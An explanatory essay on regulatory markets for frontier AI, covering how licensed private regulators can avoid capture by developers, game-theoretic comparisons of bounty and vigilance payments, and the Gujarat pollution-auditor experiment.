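# How private AI safety regulators can stay independent of developers and still work with them

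## What is a regulatory market, and why must its regulators be both independent and close to developers?

In a regulatory market, a government sets the outcomes an industry must reach, and companies must buy regulation from private organisations that the government licenses. These private regulators write the detailed rules, run the tests and compete for customers. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed the scheme for artificial intelligence in a paper dated December 2019, and published a longer version in a law journal in Winter 2026. For the most capable ("frontier") AI models, the regulated companies would be developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

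A private regulator would have to stay independent of the developers it regulates, because a company that controls its own regulator is in practice regulating itself. It would also have to work closely with them, because the developers have the models and employ most of the people who understand them. Meeting both requirements is much of the difficulty in designing a regulatory market.

### How the scheme would work

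*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes a market with three actors. The government sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, work out how to achieve those outcomes and must show the government that their methods work before they get a licence. The regulated companies, called targets, must sign a contract with a licensed regulator. That contract and the government's authorisation give the regulator the power to impose requirements and collect fines. The government audits the regulators and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of any that fail to achieve the outcomes.

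A regulated company can choose its regulator and switch to another. Clark and Hadfield want regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how much safety they deliver, since the licence is supposed to set the level of safety. This only works if the government can tell whether a regulator is delivering that level. Where it can't, the easiest way for a regulator to please a company is to ask less of it, and nothing in the market itself prevents that.

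In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) give an example involving biological weapons. A government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company. (Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harmful things it can be made to do.) An expert group judges licence applicants against a general principle: their testing must justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks won't get a model to give terrorists meaningful help in making certain toxins. The group decides what counts as "high confidence", keeps re-examining licensed companies, and may add specific metrics as the science improves.

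The 2026 article presents regulatory markets as a solution to two problems. One is a "technical deficit": governments say that AI must be fair, robust or explainable without saying how a system must perform to qualify. Under Canada's toy rules, by contrast, a doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. AI law has very few requirements this specific. Governments have mostly hoped that industry standards bodies will fill in the details, but Hadfield and Clark found that the main standard for managing AI systems, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), leaves the technical choices to the company, which sets its own objectives and assesses its own impacts.

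Leaving those choices to industry also creates what Hadfield and Clark call a "democratic deficit", in which private actors who answer to no electorate settle questions of value. Few people object to engineers deciding how to stop steamboat boilers from exploding, but deciding how much discrimination to tolerate in a hiring system is a value judgment. Most of the people who write ISO standards work for the companies that will adopt them. The public can't easily read the standards, either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, and the licence barred them from sharing copies.

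In a regulatory market, private investment is supposed to supply the missing technical methods, while elected governments keep control of the goals. A government would also have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

The proposal came partly from inside the industry. The first paper listed Clark at OpenAI, and Hadfield at OpenAI, the University of Toronto and other research institutes. By 2026 Clark was at Anthropic, and Hadfield was at Johns Hopkins University and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. These affiliations don't make the argument wrong, and both papers discuss the danger of industry control at some length. But the affiliations do illustrate that danger, because people working for AI developers helped design a system that would oversee their employers.

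### What capture is

Clark and Hadfield wrote in the first paper that private regulators must be "neither formally nor informally controlled or captured by targets". Regulatory capture has a large literature, mostly about government agencies. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a common definition from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Under that definition, capture occurs when an industry's own "intent and action" consistently or repeatedly move regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests.

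*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not be corrupt and often grows out of ordinary contact between regulators and companies, especially in complex technical fields. A private regulator that drifted toward developers because its staff liked and admired them would fail the public just as badly as a corrupt one, whether or not anyone at the developer intended it. So it makes sense to define capture broadly, as any state in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.

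Writing on ProMarket, Carpenter concedes that "the public interest" is hard to define and suggests looking for it in the laws that elected representatives have passed. A regulatory market has a slight advantage here, because the government must state the outcomes it wants in advance and can compare a regulator's results with them. This advantage is smaller when the stated outcome is vague, such as "high confidence".

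Carpenter and Moss also warn against seeing capture everywhere. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. The older such a commission gets, Olney wrote, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter is an interested party's prediction and does not show what the commission later did, yet scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Likewise, a close relationship between an AI developer and its regulator is a reason to investigate whether capture has occurred, but does not prove it.

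### Five channels of influence

Money is the most obvious way for developers to influence a regulator, because a regulator that depends on fees from the companies it judges has a reason not to upset them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls this risk "evaluator capture" and compares it to that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for the ratings. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same objection to recent US proposals and laws on independent verification organisations (IVOs), the American name for licensed bodies that certify AI developers. Developers would typically select and pay these bodies.

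Future contracts give developers a separate way to influence a regulator, which may already have been paid for this year's work but fears losing next year's. Clark and Hadfield want developers to have the right to switch regulators because it pushes regulators to innovate, but that right also lets developers threaten to leave. They cite research on the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which recovered from a blow to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a private regulator could lose a large part of its income if one left.

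Jobs can influence individual inspectors, who may hope to be hired by a developer or may have come from one. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and took a senior post at a regulated company just over a year later. They consider capture plausible but unproven in this case. Movement between AI developers and the organizations that evaluate them is already common. Hadfield and Clark note that Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

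A developer can also influence a regulator by controlling its access to information, without paying or hiring anyone. Unless a law or contract requires otherwise, the developer decides which models, records and staff an outsider can see. A regulator that depends on the developer's goodwill for access has a reason to be agreeable. Even a regulator that judges the evidence honestly may reach the developer's conclusions if it sees only what the developer selects. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this imbalance of knowledge gives regulated companies a natural opportunity to become the regulators themselves.

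Shared beliefs and friendships are probably the hardest channel of industry influence to police. The people qualified to regulate AI often trained with the people who build it and move in the same professional circles. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn in *Both Eyes Open* that this can produce group-think about the risks that ends up serving the industry. This can happen even when everyone involved is sincere.

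The channel of influence matters because a remedy for one may not affect the others. If a government paid regulators out of taxes, developers could no longer influence them through fees, but the regulators would still depend just as much on developers for information.

### Why distance is dangerous too

A regulator kept apart from developers can't detect much, even though separation would be a simple answer to all five channels. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, observe that the people who understand AI best are overwhelmingly the ones building and selling it, and that much of the knowledge needed is proprietary. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, the published version of the 2023 paper, add that the audits that give direct evidence of danger are the most expensive kind, and probably need the sort of talent and experience that companies like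 OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built up.

A law could compel some of this access by requiring a developer to hand over a model and its records. But a regulator still needs to know what to ask for and how to interpret what it gets, and that knowledge mostly comes from people who have done the work. Clark and Hadfield planned for this. They imagined OpenAI's safety and policy team leaving to form a start-up that sells regulatory services to AI companies. They also expected companies to share data more readily with a private regulator, under contract, than with a government that might misuse it. Both ideas rely on closeness to developers to make the regulator competent, but that closeness also gives developers a way to influence the regulator through jobs and shared beliefs.

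Hostility between regulators and developers can also do harm. Bova and colleagues point out that advocates for AI safety often work inside AI companies, so a regime that sets regulators against those companies could make it harder to agree on what the risks are. They also worry that industry, or academics aligned with it, would retaliate by denouncing the regulators. This is one reason they oppose "bounty incentives", government payments that a regulator earns only by catching unsafe behaviour. They prefer "vigilant incentives", which the regulator receives unless it is found to have missed unsafe behaviour. But they accept that a regulator without independence could be worse than none, because its approval would be a smokescreen that discourages governments from stepping in.

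Bova and colleagues nevertheless think that, with carefully designed incentives, a regulatory market can operate independently of industry "without harming relationships between AI Safety advocates and labs developing AI Capabilities".

Their paper asserts this without showing it. In its mathematical model, regulators choose only whether to invest in good detection, and companies choose whether to be safe. The model leaves out bribes, job offers and friendships between companies and regulators, as well as conflicts between safety advocates and their employers. The paper acknowledges that it neither models regulatory capture nor claims to solve it. It argues informally that a thriving market would have many regulators with overlapping duties, so even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them, and that a government monitor would make collusion harder to hide. The point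 about the monitor seems right to me, and to both critics of self-regulation and supporters of markets. The point about numbers is weaker because a developer needs to win over only the regulator it has hired. Overlap helps if several regulators examine the same developer, but the basic scheme requires only one.

### Evaluators are not yet regulators

No frontier developer has yet had to answer to a full private regulator of the kind Clark and Hadfield describe. Instead, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models by agreement with the developer. They have no legal power to enter a developer's premises, impose fines or delay a release, and a developer that dislikes their terms can decline to work with them. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* says that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to be sure of improving safety.

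The difference affects how much we can learn from today's arrangements. Evaluators' experience shows what access developers will grant voluntarily, but developers may be more guarded with a regulator that can punish them. Developers would also gain more from capturing a private regulator than an evaluator, because a licensed regulator's favourable decision satisfies the law, while an evaluator's favourable report helps their reputation. However, a private regulator could lose its licence, a risk that evaluators don't face.

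A government building a regulatory market would have to decide whether to reward regulators for catching violations or for staying vigilant, and whether developers should choose and pay them. It would also have to judge when competition between regulators stops protecting their independence and starts rewarding leniency. Evaluators could work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee, but they would need rules on taking jobs there, owning its shares and befriending its staff. Safety advocates also risk losing their independence when they cooperate with developers whose regulation they want to strengthen. A public body would have to license the private regulators and check their work, with enough skill to notice when one stops looking for violations.

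## Should private regulators be paid for catching violations or for staying vigilant?

Careful regulation costs more than careless regulation because it requires better tools and staff who are harder to find. A government may struggle to tell the two apart, and if it pays every private regulator the same flat fee, a careless one keeps more of the money. To change how regulators behave, the government has to tie payment to something it can observe. Bounty incentives tie payment to the violations a regulator catches, while vigilant incentives tie it to the violations a regulator is found to have missed.

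Bova and colleagues compared the two kinds of payment in a mathematical model and firmly favored paying for vigilance. Their argument mostly holds under their assumptions about who can see what, but when some of these are relaxed, the payment for vigilance has to be considerably larger than the paper suggests.

### The race between developers

The model begins with two developers racing to build a transformative AI system. *To regulate or not* (2019) set out the original version of this race. The payoffs come from a simplified version in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020).

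In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, at a cost $c$, or skips them. Skipping them makes the developer $s$ times as fast, so it beats a safe rival to the prize, $B$, but with probability $p_r$ a disaster then wipes out all its winnings. Payoffs are averaged per round, and a race between two safe developers lasts $W$ rounds on average, so the prize enters the payoffs as $B/W$.

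In the paper's main example $B/W$ is 100, precautions cost 1, skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Putting these values into the payoffs gives the top half of the table below. The bottom half adds a high-quality regulator, which catches an unsafe developer with probability 0.6 and slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

| Developer's choice | Payoff if rival is safe | Payoff if rival is unsafe |
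|---|---|---|
| Safe, no effective regulator | 49 | −1 |
| Unsafe, no effective regulator | 60 | 30 |
| Safe, high-quality regulator | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe, high-quality regulator | 44 | 25 |

(Both versions of the paper print the payoff of an unsafe developer against a safe one without the factor $s$. The thresholds below need it, so the table restores it.)

Without an effective regulator, each developer does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. Both then earn 30, although each would earn 49 if both were safe. A high-quality regulator makes safety the better choice for each developer regardless of what its rival does. The regulator does not have to catch every unsafe developer to achieve this, as long as being unsafe earns less on average than being safe.

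The dilemma arises only for some combinations of risk and speed. Two unsafe developers together earn less than two safe ones when $(1-p_r)s < 1$, ignoring the small cost of precautions. Developers who copy each other's successes, however, tend to settle on whichever strategy does better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safety passes that harder test only when $3(1-p_r)s < 1$. Between the two thresholds is what Bova and colleagues call the "dilemma zone":

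$$1 - \frac{1}{s} < p_r < 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

At a speed advantage of 1.5, the dilemma zone runs from a 33% risk of disaster to a 78% risk. (Bova and colleagues write the thresholds in terms of $p = 1 - p_r$ and reverse the inequality signs, but their charts and examples fit the version above, which Han and colleagues give.) Above the zone, developers choose safety unprompted. In the model, recklessness below the zone benefits society because the gain in speed outweighs the expected loss. *To regulate or not* warns that reversing developers' behaviour outside the dilemma zone would lower welfare.

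The basic model defines social welfare narrowly, as the sum of the developers' own payoffs, so it counts the winnings a developer loses in a disaster but not any harm to the public. Bova and colleagues give an illustrative example in which large language models carry a disaster risk of around 50% and a speed advantage of around four, and conclude that regulation would mainly slow down useful work. The arithmetic is right, since going four times as fast with even odds of losing everything doubles the expected payoff, but few people outside the industry would accept those odds if the disaster could harm them too.

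### What each payment does to a regulator

Private regulators move first, each choosing to be high or low quality. A high-quality regulator has a net profit of $r_h = -1$ before any government payment and a detection rate of $p_h = 0.6$. A low-quality regulator has a net profit of $r_l = 0$ and a detection rate of $p_l = 0$. Developers see which kind they face and then follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality regulator.

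The government pays the regulator $g$ for each developer it regulates, and the paper's main value for $g$ is 1.2. The next table shows the regulator's profit in each case.

| Developers are | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | $r_h$ = −1 | $r_l$ = 0 | $r_h + g$ = 0.2 | $r_l + g$ = 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | $r_h + gp_h$ = −0.28 | $r_l + gp_l$ = 0 | $r_h + gp_h^2$ = −0.57 | $r_l + gp_l^2$ = 0 |
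| Safe only under high quality | $r_h$ = −1 | $r_l + gp_l$ = 0 | $r_h + g$ = 0.2 | $r_l + gp_l^2$ = 0 |

The squares presumably appear because developers race in pairs, and a regulator keeps its vigilant payment only if it catches both unsafe developers.

The bottom row shows why bounties don't encourage regulators to invest in quality. If a regulator on bounties invests in quality, the conditional developers notice and become safe, so the regulator has spent 1 and earns no bounty. A low-quality regulator also earns nothing, but it spends nothing. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because the high-quality regulator still has no violations to catch. If low-quality regulators catch the occasional violation, a larger bounty increases their advantage, since only they have violations to catch.

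Under vigilant incentives the high-quality regulator keeps its payment precisely because its developers are behaving, and ends up with 0.2. The low-quality regulator lets unsafe developers through, loses its payment and ends up with 0. A regulator that foresees how conditional developers will react therefore chooses quality when

$$r_h + g > r_l + g\,p_l^2$$

Collecting the terms in $g$ gives

$$g > \frac{r_l - r_h}{1 - p_l^2}$$

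With the paper's values, the right-hand side is 1, so the payment only has to cover the extra cost of quality. If low-quality regulators had a detection rate of 0.5, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because they would sometimes keep it by luck.

In the other two rows, vigilant incentives don't encourage quality. When developers are always safe, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2. When developers are always unsafe, the careful regulator makes a loss because it catches both developers only 36% of the time. Vigilant incentives therefore depend on developers adjusting to the regulator they face, and they reward carelessness if developers stop adjusting.

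### How strategies spread by imitation

Bova and colleagues don't assume that anyone works all this out. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever seems to be succeeding. There are 50 regulators and 50 developers. From time to time one of them looks at a randomly chosen peer and copies that peer's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better the peer is doing and $\beta$ sets how sharply players respond to the difference. Very rarely, a player tries a strategy at random, which then either takes over its population or dies out before the next experiment. The whole system therefore moves among six states, one for each pairing of a regulator strategy with a developer strategy, and the model's output is the share of time it spends in each.

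Paying regulators bounties for catching violations does not keep them vigilant. If regulators happen to become careful, developers become safe or conditionally safe. Regulators then find nothing to catch and give up, and developers go back to cutting corners. The system mostly stays in this state in the long run, with no regulator investing in vigilance and developers behaving as though the regulatory market did not exist.

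With vigilant incentives, the most common state in the dilemma zone pairs high-quality regulators with conditional developers, but it isn't permanent. While regulators are careful, conditional developers and always-safe developers behave identically, so the population can drift toward always being safe. Regulators then start to slack off, because they still collect 1.2 when they do. Unsafe behaviour returns, and the population has to move back to high-quality regulators and conditional developers. Some regulators are therefore low quality at any given time, even under the better incentive.

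The 2024 journal version makes the same argument, using "adversarial incentives" for bounties and "auditing ecosystem" for the regulatory market. In it, Bova and colleagues also argue that the success of bug bounties doesn't undermine their conclusion. Software companies pay outside researchers to report security flaws, and the evidence suggests that these programmes find flaws consistently and cheaply. But a company offers a bug bounty on its own product, usually isn't punished for the flaws researchers find, and pays the best researchers the most. If a regulator began penalising developers based on bug-bounty reports, Bova and colleagues expect the bounties to fail as they do in the model.

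A new appendix tests how far the results depend on the chosen numbers. Cutting the number of regulators from 50 to 10 makes no difference, although the model leaves out competition between regulators. Cutting the number of developers to 10 weakens vigilant incentives, because developers' behaviour becomes noisier and regulators invest less where investment matters. The second result is more worrying for frontier AI, which has few developers.

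The appendix also reports that giving 20% of the money as bounties "completely destabilises" the system, while 10% does little harm. The payoff table suggests that this is because bounties take money away from the vigilant payment. With a total payment of 1.2, a 20% bounty share leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, which no longer covers the cost of quality, while a 10% share leaves 1.08, which does. The tipping point should be about 17%. If this explanation is right, a government could add a modest bounty on top of an adequate vigilant payment without destabilising the system in this model, though the bounty might still tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations, as Bova and colleagues fear.

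Vigilant incentives have a related weakness, which the paper doesn't discuss because its model has no false alarms. A regulator that loses money only for missed violations can protect itself by flagging everything. A real scheme would need some penalty for unfounded accusations, whether it paid regulators for catching violations or for staying vigilant.

### How much detection, and how much money?

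In the model, the best detection rate for a high-quality regulator is around 0.6, so more detection is not always better. The race payoffs show roughly why. At a speed advantage of 1.5, unregulated developers choose safety only when the risk of disaster exceeds 78%, although safety is better for society above 33%. By the same calculation as before, a detection rate of 0.6 lowers the developers' threshold to about 41%. A rate of 0.7 lowers it to about 22%, so developers also take precautions at risks below 33%, where they are wasteful in the model.

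The best rate also depends on the punishment. Barring a developer from the race would deter it even if regulators were poor at detecting violations, but Bova and colleagues doubt that a government could do this to a powerful company. They point to Microsoft, which fought antitrust cases and still operates in the same markets. Their compromise is to slow an offender to half speed.

Expected welfare jumps once the payment $g$ passes 1, where high-quality regulation becomes profitable against conditional developers. Raising the payment further produces more high-quality regulation, and eventually too much. If the payment is large enough, regulators stay careful even when developers will be unsafe regardless, and they punish developers in low-risk cases where faster development gives higher welfare in the model. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation, and they accept some unsafe behaviour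 in the dilemma zone to avoid it. The appendix shows regulators switching to this behaviour at a payment of 2. The printed payoffs imply a threshold of about 2.8, since $0.36g$ must exceed 1, so the table and the simulation may not match exactly.

These warnings matter much less once the model includes harm to the public. The paper tests two changes to its model. In one, a disaster harms every developer, which widens the dilemma zone but also makes developers easier to deter. In the other, disasters harm outsiders. If that harm reaches, for example, 20% of the benefit society gets from having the technology as soon as possible, a regulatory market improves welfare significantly more. When the harm to outsiders is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern, and larger payments and higher detection rates become worthwhile. This version of the model is the relevant one for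 anyone who thinks frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and the basic version's conclusion that payments should be kept low doesn't hold in it.

The same point weakens the paper's comparison with direct government regulation. Bova and colleagues assume that a government regulator would detect violations at the same rate as a good private one and would never let its standards slip. Unlike the regulatory market, this government regulator eliminates unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. But it also punishes developers outside the zone, which greatly reduces welfare. Private regulators give up when they can't deter developers and won't be paid, so they mostly leave developers alone in low-risk cases.

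How much this matters depends on how common low-risk cases are. The paper's welfare average gives equal weight to every risk from 0 to 100% and every speed advantage from 1 to 5. Over that range, about 60% of cases fall below the dilemma zone and only 27% fall inside it, so a regulator that never stands down is bound to look bad on this average. A government regulator that could stand down where risks were low would avoid this criticism, and one facing serious public harms would have less reason to stand down. The paper calls the two approaches complements.

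### When developers can't see how hard a regulator works

In the model, developers can tell a high-quality regulator from a low-quality one before deciding how to behave, while the government can judge only by what goes wrong later. This is plausible up to a point. A developer sees which tests a regulator runs and whether its staff ask good questions, and it has no reason to report a lax regulator.

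But the result holds only if developers can accurately judge their own regulator's quality. If they could judge only the average quality of regulators, one regulator's decision to invest would hardly change how its own developers behaved. The investment would lose money if those developers were unsafe, and if they were safe, the regulator could save the cost and still be paid. Either way, the regulator would no longer gain by investing in quality at $g = 1.2$.

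Hidden effort also changes the verdict on bounties. Economists have long studied "inspection games", in which an inspector decides whether to check and a subject decides whether to comply, neither seeing the other's choice first. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply one to language models, with a "solver" that may give a wrong answer and an "auditor" that earns a reward for catching it. At the game's equilibrium, the share of violations is

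$$\frac{\text{cost of checking} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{reward for a catch} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}$$

With a checking cost of 1, a bounty of 10 and no cost for false alarms, 10% of behaviour stays unsafe. So bounties reduce violations here, and larger ones reduce them further. But they can't eliminate violations, because an inspector paid per violation caught has no reason to check if there are none. Bounties fail completely in Bova and colleagues' model because developers can tell in advance that an inspector will check them.

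The formula contains no term for the violator's punishment, so in theory raising the fine doesn't change the rate of violations but makes inspectors check less often. This result is known as the "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments cited by Agarwal and colleagues, higher punishments did reduce inspection, but potential offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts.

The equilibrium isn't stable either, and Agarwal and colleagues argue for changing the rewards as behaviour changes. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in both roles on programming tasks while a controller switched among eight sets of rewards, which cut wrong answers by up to 52%. A government could also revise its payments over time, but this would be harder because regulators and developers, unlike the language models, can lobby over revisions.

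A related model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes users as a third group, who do part of the government's job by deciding whether to adopt AI. Regulators receive funding only when people use AI. If users adopt it without regard to who regulates it, regulators always do better by saving the cost of enforcement. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers can produce a cycle in which violations appear, regulators start enforcing, developers comply, regulators stop enforcing because there are few violations to be rewarded for, and violations return. This is better than permanent collapse, but it still leaves long periods without enforcement.

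The cycle breaks when users refuse to adopt AI whose regulator has a bad reputation. With funding worth 4 and enforcement costing 0.5, a regulator with a good reputation gains 3.5 and one with a bad reputation gets nothing. This is a vigilant incentive paid by the public, since the regulator earns it while nothing is going wrong. It also has the same limit, because the mechanism fails when enforcement costs 5, more than the funding is worth. The original model's three authors all worked on this one too, so the agreement between the two models isn't independent confirmation.

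Users would need a way to know which regulators are good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a "commentariat" that can choose to investigate developers and regulators, which raises the question of when commentators would have enough incentive to do so. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish their planned tests in advance, so that outsiders can judge their effort without waiting for an accident. A government could then also pay for effort directly and rely less on punishing regulators for what they miss.

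### Do people in a race respond to risk?

All of these models assume that developers compare their options and move toward whichever pays more. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the race with human players. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately. Those choices also increased the player's private risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

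Players at 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as players at 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, didn't predict unsafe choices either. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe move by the opponent just before it. Players were also more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were falling behind.

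The finding bears on vigilant incentives, which work by making unsafe behaviour less profitable on average, although the experiment had no regulator and its participants were ordinary people playing for modest stakes, not AI company boards. If developers respond mostly to each other, raising the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.6 may change their behaviour less than the payoffs imply, and seeing one rival get away with unsafe behaviour may change it a lot. The conditional developers in Bova and colleagues' model react to their regulator but never to their rival. Han and colleagues had found that adding a strategy of copying the rival's last move made no difference to the race, but Fernández Domingos and Han needed such strategies to reproduce what people did.

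The winner-takes-all prize is also open to question. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that advanced AI may support several coexisting solutions, and that few attempts have been made to quantify the effects of AI regulation. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play regulators, developers and users in a game where regulators may save resources by handing monitoring to private audit companies. Such games can show how language models behave in these roles, which may or may not resemble how an audit company would behave.

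### Missed violations that stay hidden, and favours from developers

The most generous assumption in the vigilant scheme is that the government always finds out when a regulator misses an unsafe developer, so the regulator always loses its payment. Bova and colleagues recognise that this requires a capable public body to monitor AI incidents, and choosing that body is a separate problem. But the government will never discover some misses, and will discover others only after the harm is done.

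The model also leaves out any favours a developer might offer in return for leniency. The paper concedes that if the prize for being first is large, such rewards "may overpower any incentives the government might offer". It calls for a model that includes collusion explicitly, but its journal version doesn't supply one, and Alalawi and colleagues' model also omits favours from developers.

A simple extension gives a sense of the scale. It is an original illustration and not a result from any of these papers. Let $d$ be the probability that the government discovers a miss, and let $v$ be the value to a regulator of pleasing its developer, measured in units of the cost of quality. Developers are conditional, as before. A high-quality regulator earns $g - 1$. A low-quality regulator misses the violation, keeps its payment with probability $1 - d$, and gains $v$, so it earns $g(1-d) + v$. Quality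 pays only when

$$g - 1 > g(1-d) + v \quad\text{or}\quad gd > 1 + v$$

If the government discovers every miss and the regulator gains nothing from pleasing the developer, this reduces to the paper's condition that $g$ must exceed 1. If the government discovers half of all misses and pleasing the developer is worth half the cost of quality, $g$ must exceed 3, well above the payment of 1.2 in the paper's main example. The table gives the minimum payment for other values.

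| Chance that a miss is discovered | No favours ($v$ = 0) | Small favours ($v$ = 0.5) | Large favours ($v$ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 60 |

The right-hand column may be plausible. In the race example above, a developer whose rival stays safe earns 49 by being safe under a strict regulator and 60 by being unsafe under a lax one. The developer therefore gains 11 from leniency, eleven times what quality costs the regulator. This comparison is loose because the paper doesn't establish that the two sets of payoffs are in the same units. But developers have far more money at stake than regulators do, and a developer could outbid a vigilant payment of 1.2 with a small part of its gain.

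Paying regulators more is an old answer to this problem. Agarwal and colleagues trace the idea to early work on the economics of law enforcement, which proposed rewarding enforcers enough to make collusion irrational. Higher pay is expensive here because the government pays every regulator whether or not any developer is misbehaving. A fine would be cheaper. If a regulator loses its payment and also pays a fine $F$ when the government discovers a miss, the condition becomes $d(g + F) > 1 + v$. With $d$ and $v$ both at 0.5, a payment of 1.2 would be enough if the fine exceeded 1.8.

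The journal version tests a penalty for negligent auditors and finds that a high enough penalty eliminates low-quality auditing at all but the lowest risks. But an honest regulator with a detection rate of 0.6 still misses four violations in ten, and it may stay out of the market if it expects to be fined for them. Bova and colleagues warn that a poorly targeted penalty could leave no auditors. They would limit the penalty to regulators that were negligent or that overstated how confident the public should be.

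Raising the chance of discovery helps more than raising the payment or the fine, because it makes both more effective. One way to do this without waiting for accidents is to test the regulator with deliberately induced violations. Agarwal and colleagues cite a result by an economist, Rahman, that occasional tests of this kind can keep a monitor honest. For example, a government could arrange for a developer to hide a known flaw in a model and see whether the regulator reports it.

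Good regulators would sometimes miss planted flaws too. Suppose the government planted one in every payment period and withdrew the payment after a single failure. A careful regulator would keep its payment 60% of the time and a careless one never would, so careful work would be worthwhile only if $0.6g$ exceeded $1 + v$, where $g$ is the payment and $v$ is the value of the developer's favours. Even with small favours of 0.5, the payment would have to exceed 2.5. Judging a regulator on its record over many planted flaws would distinguish careful regulators from careless ones more reliably, and an honest regulator wouldn't lose its income over one failure.

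## Who should choose and pay the private regulator?

Who hires a private regulator largely determines how much it gains by pleasing a developer. If the government assigns and pays the regulator, a developer that wants leniency has to offer something extra, such as a bribe or a future job. If the developer does the hiring, it doesn't have to offer anything extra, because the regulator already depends on it for the contract.

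Economists have tested a remedy for this problem on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. They stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, added surprise checks, and cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. A government couldn't simply copy the scheme for frontier AI, which has far fewer companies and no agreed way to measure safety. But several proposals for funding AI evaluation resemble parts of the experiment, and its results help in judging them.

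### Why hired auditors become lenient

A developer's right to switch regulators can encourage leniency even if the developer never threatens to use it. Regulators that write unwelcome reports lose customers, so lenient regulators end up overseeing a larger share of developers, even if every regulator sincerely believes its own reports.

The power to dismiss an auditor can matter more than the fee for any one audit. Suppose a lenient auditor has a 90% chance of keeping its client each year and a strict one has a 50% chance. The lenient auditor can expect ten years of fees, compared with two for the strict one. A bonus for one year of strict auditing is unlikely to make up for eight years of lost fees.

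Stein, Gandhi and colleagues draw the same contrast in *Public vs Private Bodies*, which compares auditing in nine industries. They describe auditors chosen by the audited company as lenient so that the company will choose them again, whereas auditors appointed by a public body have to do high-quality work to be reappointed. These are idealised types taken from the auditing literature, and the comparison doesn't measure how well either performs.

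The problem gets worse when the regulator and the developer also do other business together. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

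### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a firm that the plant hires and pays. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

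Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

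The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
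- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat inspections "backchecks".
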